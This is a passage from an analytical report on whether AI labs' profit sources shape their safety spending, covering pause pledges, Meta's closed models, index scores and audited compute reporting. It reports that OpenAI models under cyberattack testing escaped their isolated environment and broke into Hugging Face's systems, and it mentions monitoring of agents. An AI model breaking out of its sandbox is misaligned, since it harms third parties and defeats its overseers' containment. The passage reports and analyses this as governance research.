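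A lab might also spend on safety to improve its image. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called for the option of an industry-wide pause. Some observers concluded that the call was partly about the share price.

A company that cared only about its image would favour whatever looked good and cost little. Anthropic's 6% estimate doesn't fit that behaviour well, because the company could have published a more impressive number by using a broader definition. But it gained some credit for publishing any number, when none of its rivals did.

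Labs with different sources of profit have retreated from their most expensive promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. If strong distribution made companies patient, Alphabet and Meta should have found these commitments easier to keep. Their retreat suggests that fear of rivals can outweigh differences in how labs earn their profits.

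### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

Changes within one lab are more informative than differences between labs, because that lab's founders, owners and legal system mostly stay the same. The clearest case is OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

In the spring, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own teams were already using its latest model before outside experts finished their safety tests. The company had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, but it did already monitor its internal coding agents.

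In July, OpenAI was testing how well some models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for developers. On 7 August, Astra, a model still unreleased, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Astra had no part in the breach, according to Constantin.

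OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people attack them to find weaknesses. It also paused its largest planned training run, which was still on hold when OpenAI described these steps on 18 August. Smaller training jobs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. The response also included the monitoring described earlier, which had a 20% overhead.

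If a month of lead is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, losing two weeks to rivals that kept going would cost about $0.9 billion. The cost could be lower because some work continued, or higher because the largest run was delayed for more than two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI could not count on its closest rival to wait.

OpenAI's view of the danger changed between June and August, but it earned its money in much the same way, so a change in its profit source can't explain why it changed course. Under the spending rule set out earlier, doubling the estimated risk raises a lab's best level of safety spending as much as doubling the amount it could lose.

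OpenAI's source of profit may still have influenced its response. It could keep selling ChatGPT while it paused training, and most ChatGPT users were unlikely to leave over a two-week delay to a model they had never seen. A lab whose customers switch to whichever model is best might have chosen a shorter pause, but no other lab has had the same accident, so we can't check this. The breach and Astra's test results also came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the response.

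### Did the breach make safety more profitable for every lab?

The breach may have given all labs a stronger commercial interest in safety. Businesses increasingly let AI agents use their email, code and customer records. After models from a leading lab broke into another company, cautious buyers would want evidence that any lab's agents stay within their limits. If so, they would pay for containment, as they already pay for reliability. Each lab would also want its rivals to be careful, since a second breach could frighten customers away from all of them.

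The argument is plausible for agents that customers use but weaker for accidents inside a lab. Hugging Face was the victim of a test, and a business that buys an AI agent can't easily find out how the seller tests unreleased models. The business may also care less about damage to a stranger's systems than to its own. A breach at one lab can also help its rivals if customers decide that only that lab is careless.

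If the argument is right, other labs should have strengthened or publicised their own controls soon after the breach. In September, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. Its real-time checks blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by agents in August, according to IT之家. But Anthropic released these figures as part of its campaign for slower development, and might have done so even without the breach. Contracts that pay more for containment would be better evidence, but none have become public.

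### Meta closes its models

Meta changed its business model more than any other lab. From 2023 to 2025, it let anyone download the weights of its main models, the Llama series, and Zuckerberg argued that openness was safer and good for the company. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving the models away, and cheap open models put pressure on its rivals' prices. By spring 2026, its leading model was Muse Spark, whose weights it keeps private.

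Some safety spending is more worthwhile when a developer keeps a model's weights private. The developer can run filters on every conversation and improve or replace them at any time. If it releases the weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a faulty model. A closed model may also earn money that a scandal would put at risk.

Meta's index score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the two editions. The scores of the other seven companies in both editions fell by an average of 0.22, so Meta gained about 0.44 relative to them. It improved in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. We would expect this pattern if closing its models led Meta to plan more carefully for dangerous abilities while its consumer products kept causing harm.

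At the same time, Meta had new AI leaders, faced new legal requirements for safety frameworks, and was under pressure over its chatbots' conversations with children. The institute also added two indicators for current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, so the change in method may explain part of that fall.

xAI moved in the opposite direction. Its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 while its parent was becoming a major supplier of computing power to Anthropic. If SpaceX earns more from its data centres than from Grok, it has less to gain from improving Grok's safety. But xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F, and silence alone could account for some of that.

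### Audited reports of computing use

Better data would make these comparisons less speculative. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are expensive, physical, and use a lot of power, so they are harder to hide than a change in how researchers spend their time.

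In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), set out how labs could report their use of compute:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capability.
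4. An independent auditor checks the report.

One proposal is for labs to publish where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial filings.

Their example of a lab's report looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capability | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding back into training | 2% |
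| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research that does not improve capability | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, research that doesn't improve capability takes 4 of the 68 points used for research, or about 6%, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety. Adding the classifiers would double the safety total, to 8% of all compute. A standard report would show both figures, so a lab could not report only the one that looked better.

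Dean and Larsen's proposal is meant to slow AI development, so it counts any work that improves capability as capability research, even if the work also makes models safer. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defends similar strictness, arguing that counting some harmless work as capability research is better than letting a lab relabel capability research as safety. For comparing safety spending, though, it would be better to report work with both effects as a separate category. Otherwise, a lab that makes its products safer in ways customers value might appear to do no safety work.

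Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to check both how a lab uses the chips it has declared and whether it uses any others. For example, a lab could rent chips through another company and run its forbidden research on them.

Dean and Larsen think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than safety research's entire 4% share in the example. Auditors could then confirm that a lab had cut capability research from 64% to 19%, but not that it had raised safety research from 4% to 5%. To measure safety spending well, auditors would need to examine safety research more closely than the other categories.

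With good reports, researchers could test the effect of profit sources directly. Ten labs reporting every two weeks would produce 260 reports a year. When a rival released a better model, a lab that depended on quality would lose more of its expected profit than one that depended on distribution. If the profit source matters, the share each lab spends on safety should then change differently. When chips became scarce, researchers could check whether labs that sell a lot of inference cut their classifiers more than other labs did. Comparing each lab with its own past would remove the effect of beliefs and ownership that hadn't changed. With only ten labs, one unusual company could still distort the result.

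Labs would also need to report how long they delay releases and why, how many customers they turn away, and how many people work on safety, because compute reports would not cover these. The institute already asks labs in its survey how long outside testers have access before a release, and OpenAI answered more than two weeks.

The labs with the most informative data may be the least willing to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an outside evaluation with unusual access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A lab that profits from being ahead has a reason to protect such details. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed evidence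 and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. An auditor of compute reports would need the same right. Broad categories such as "safety research" should reveal much less to a rival than the evidence METR had to leave out.
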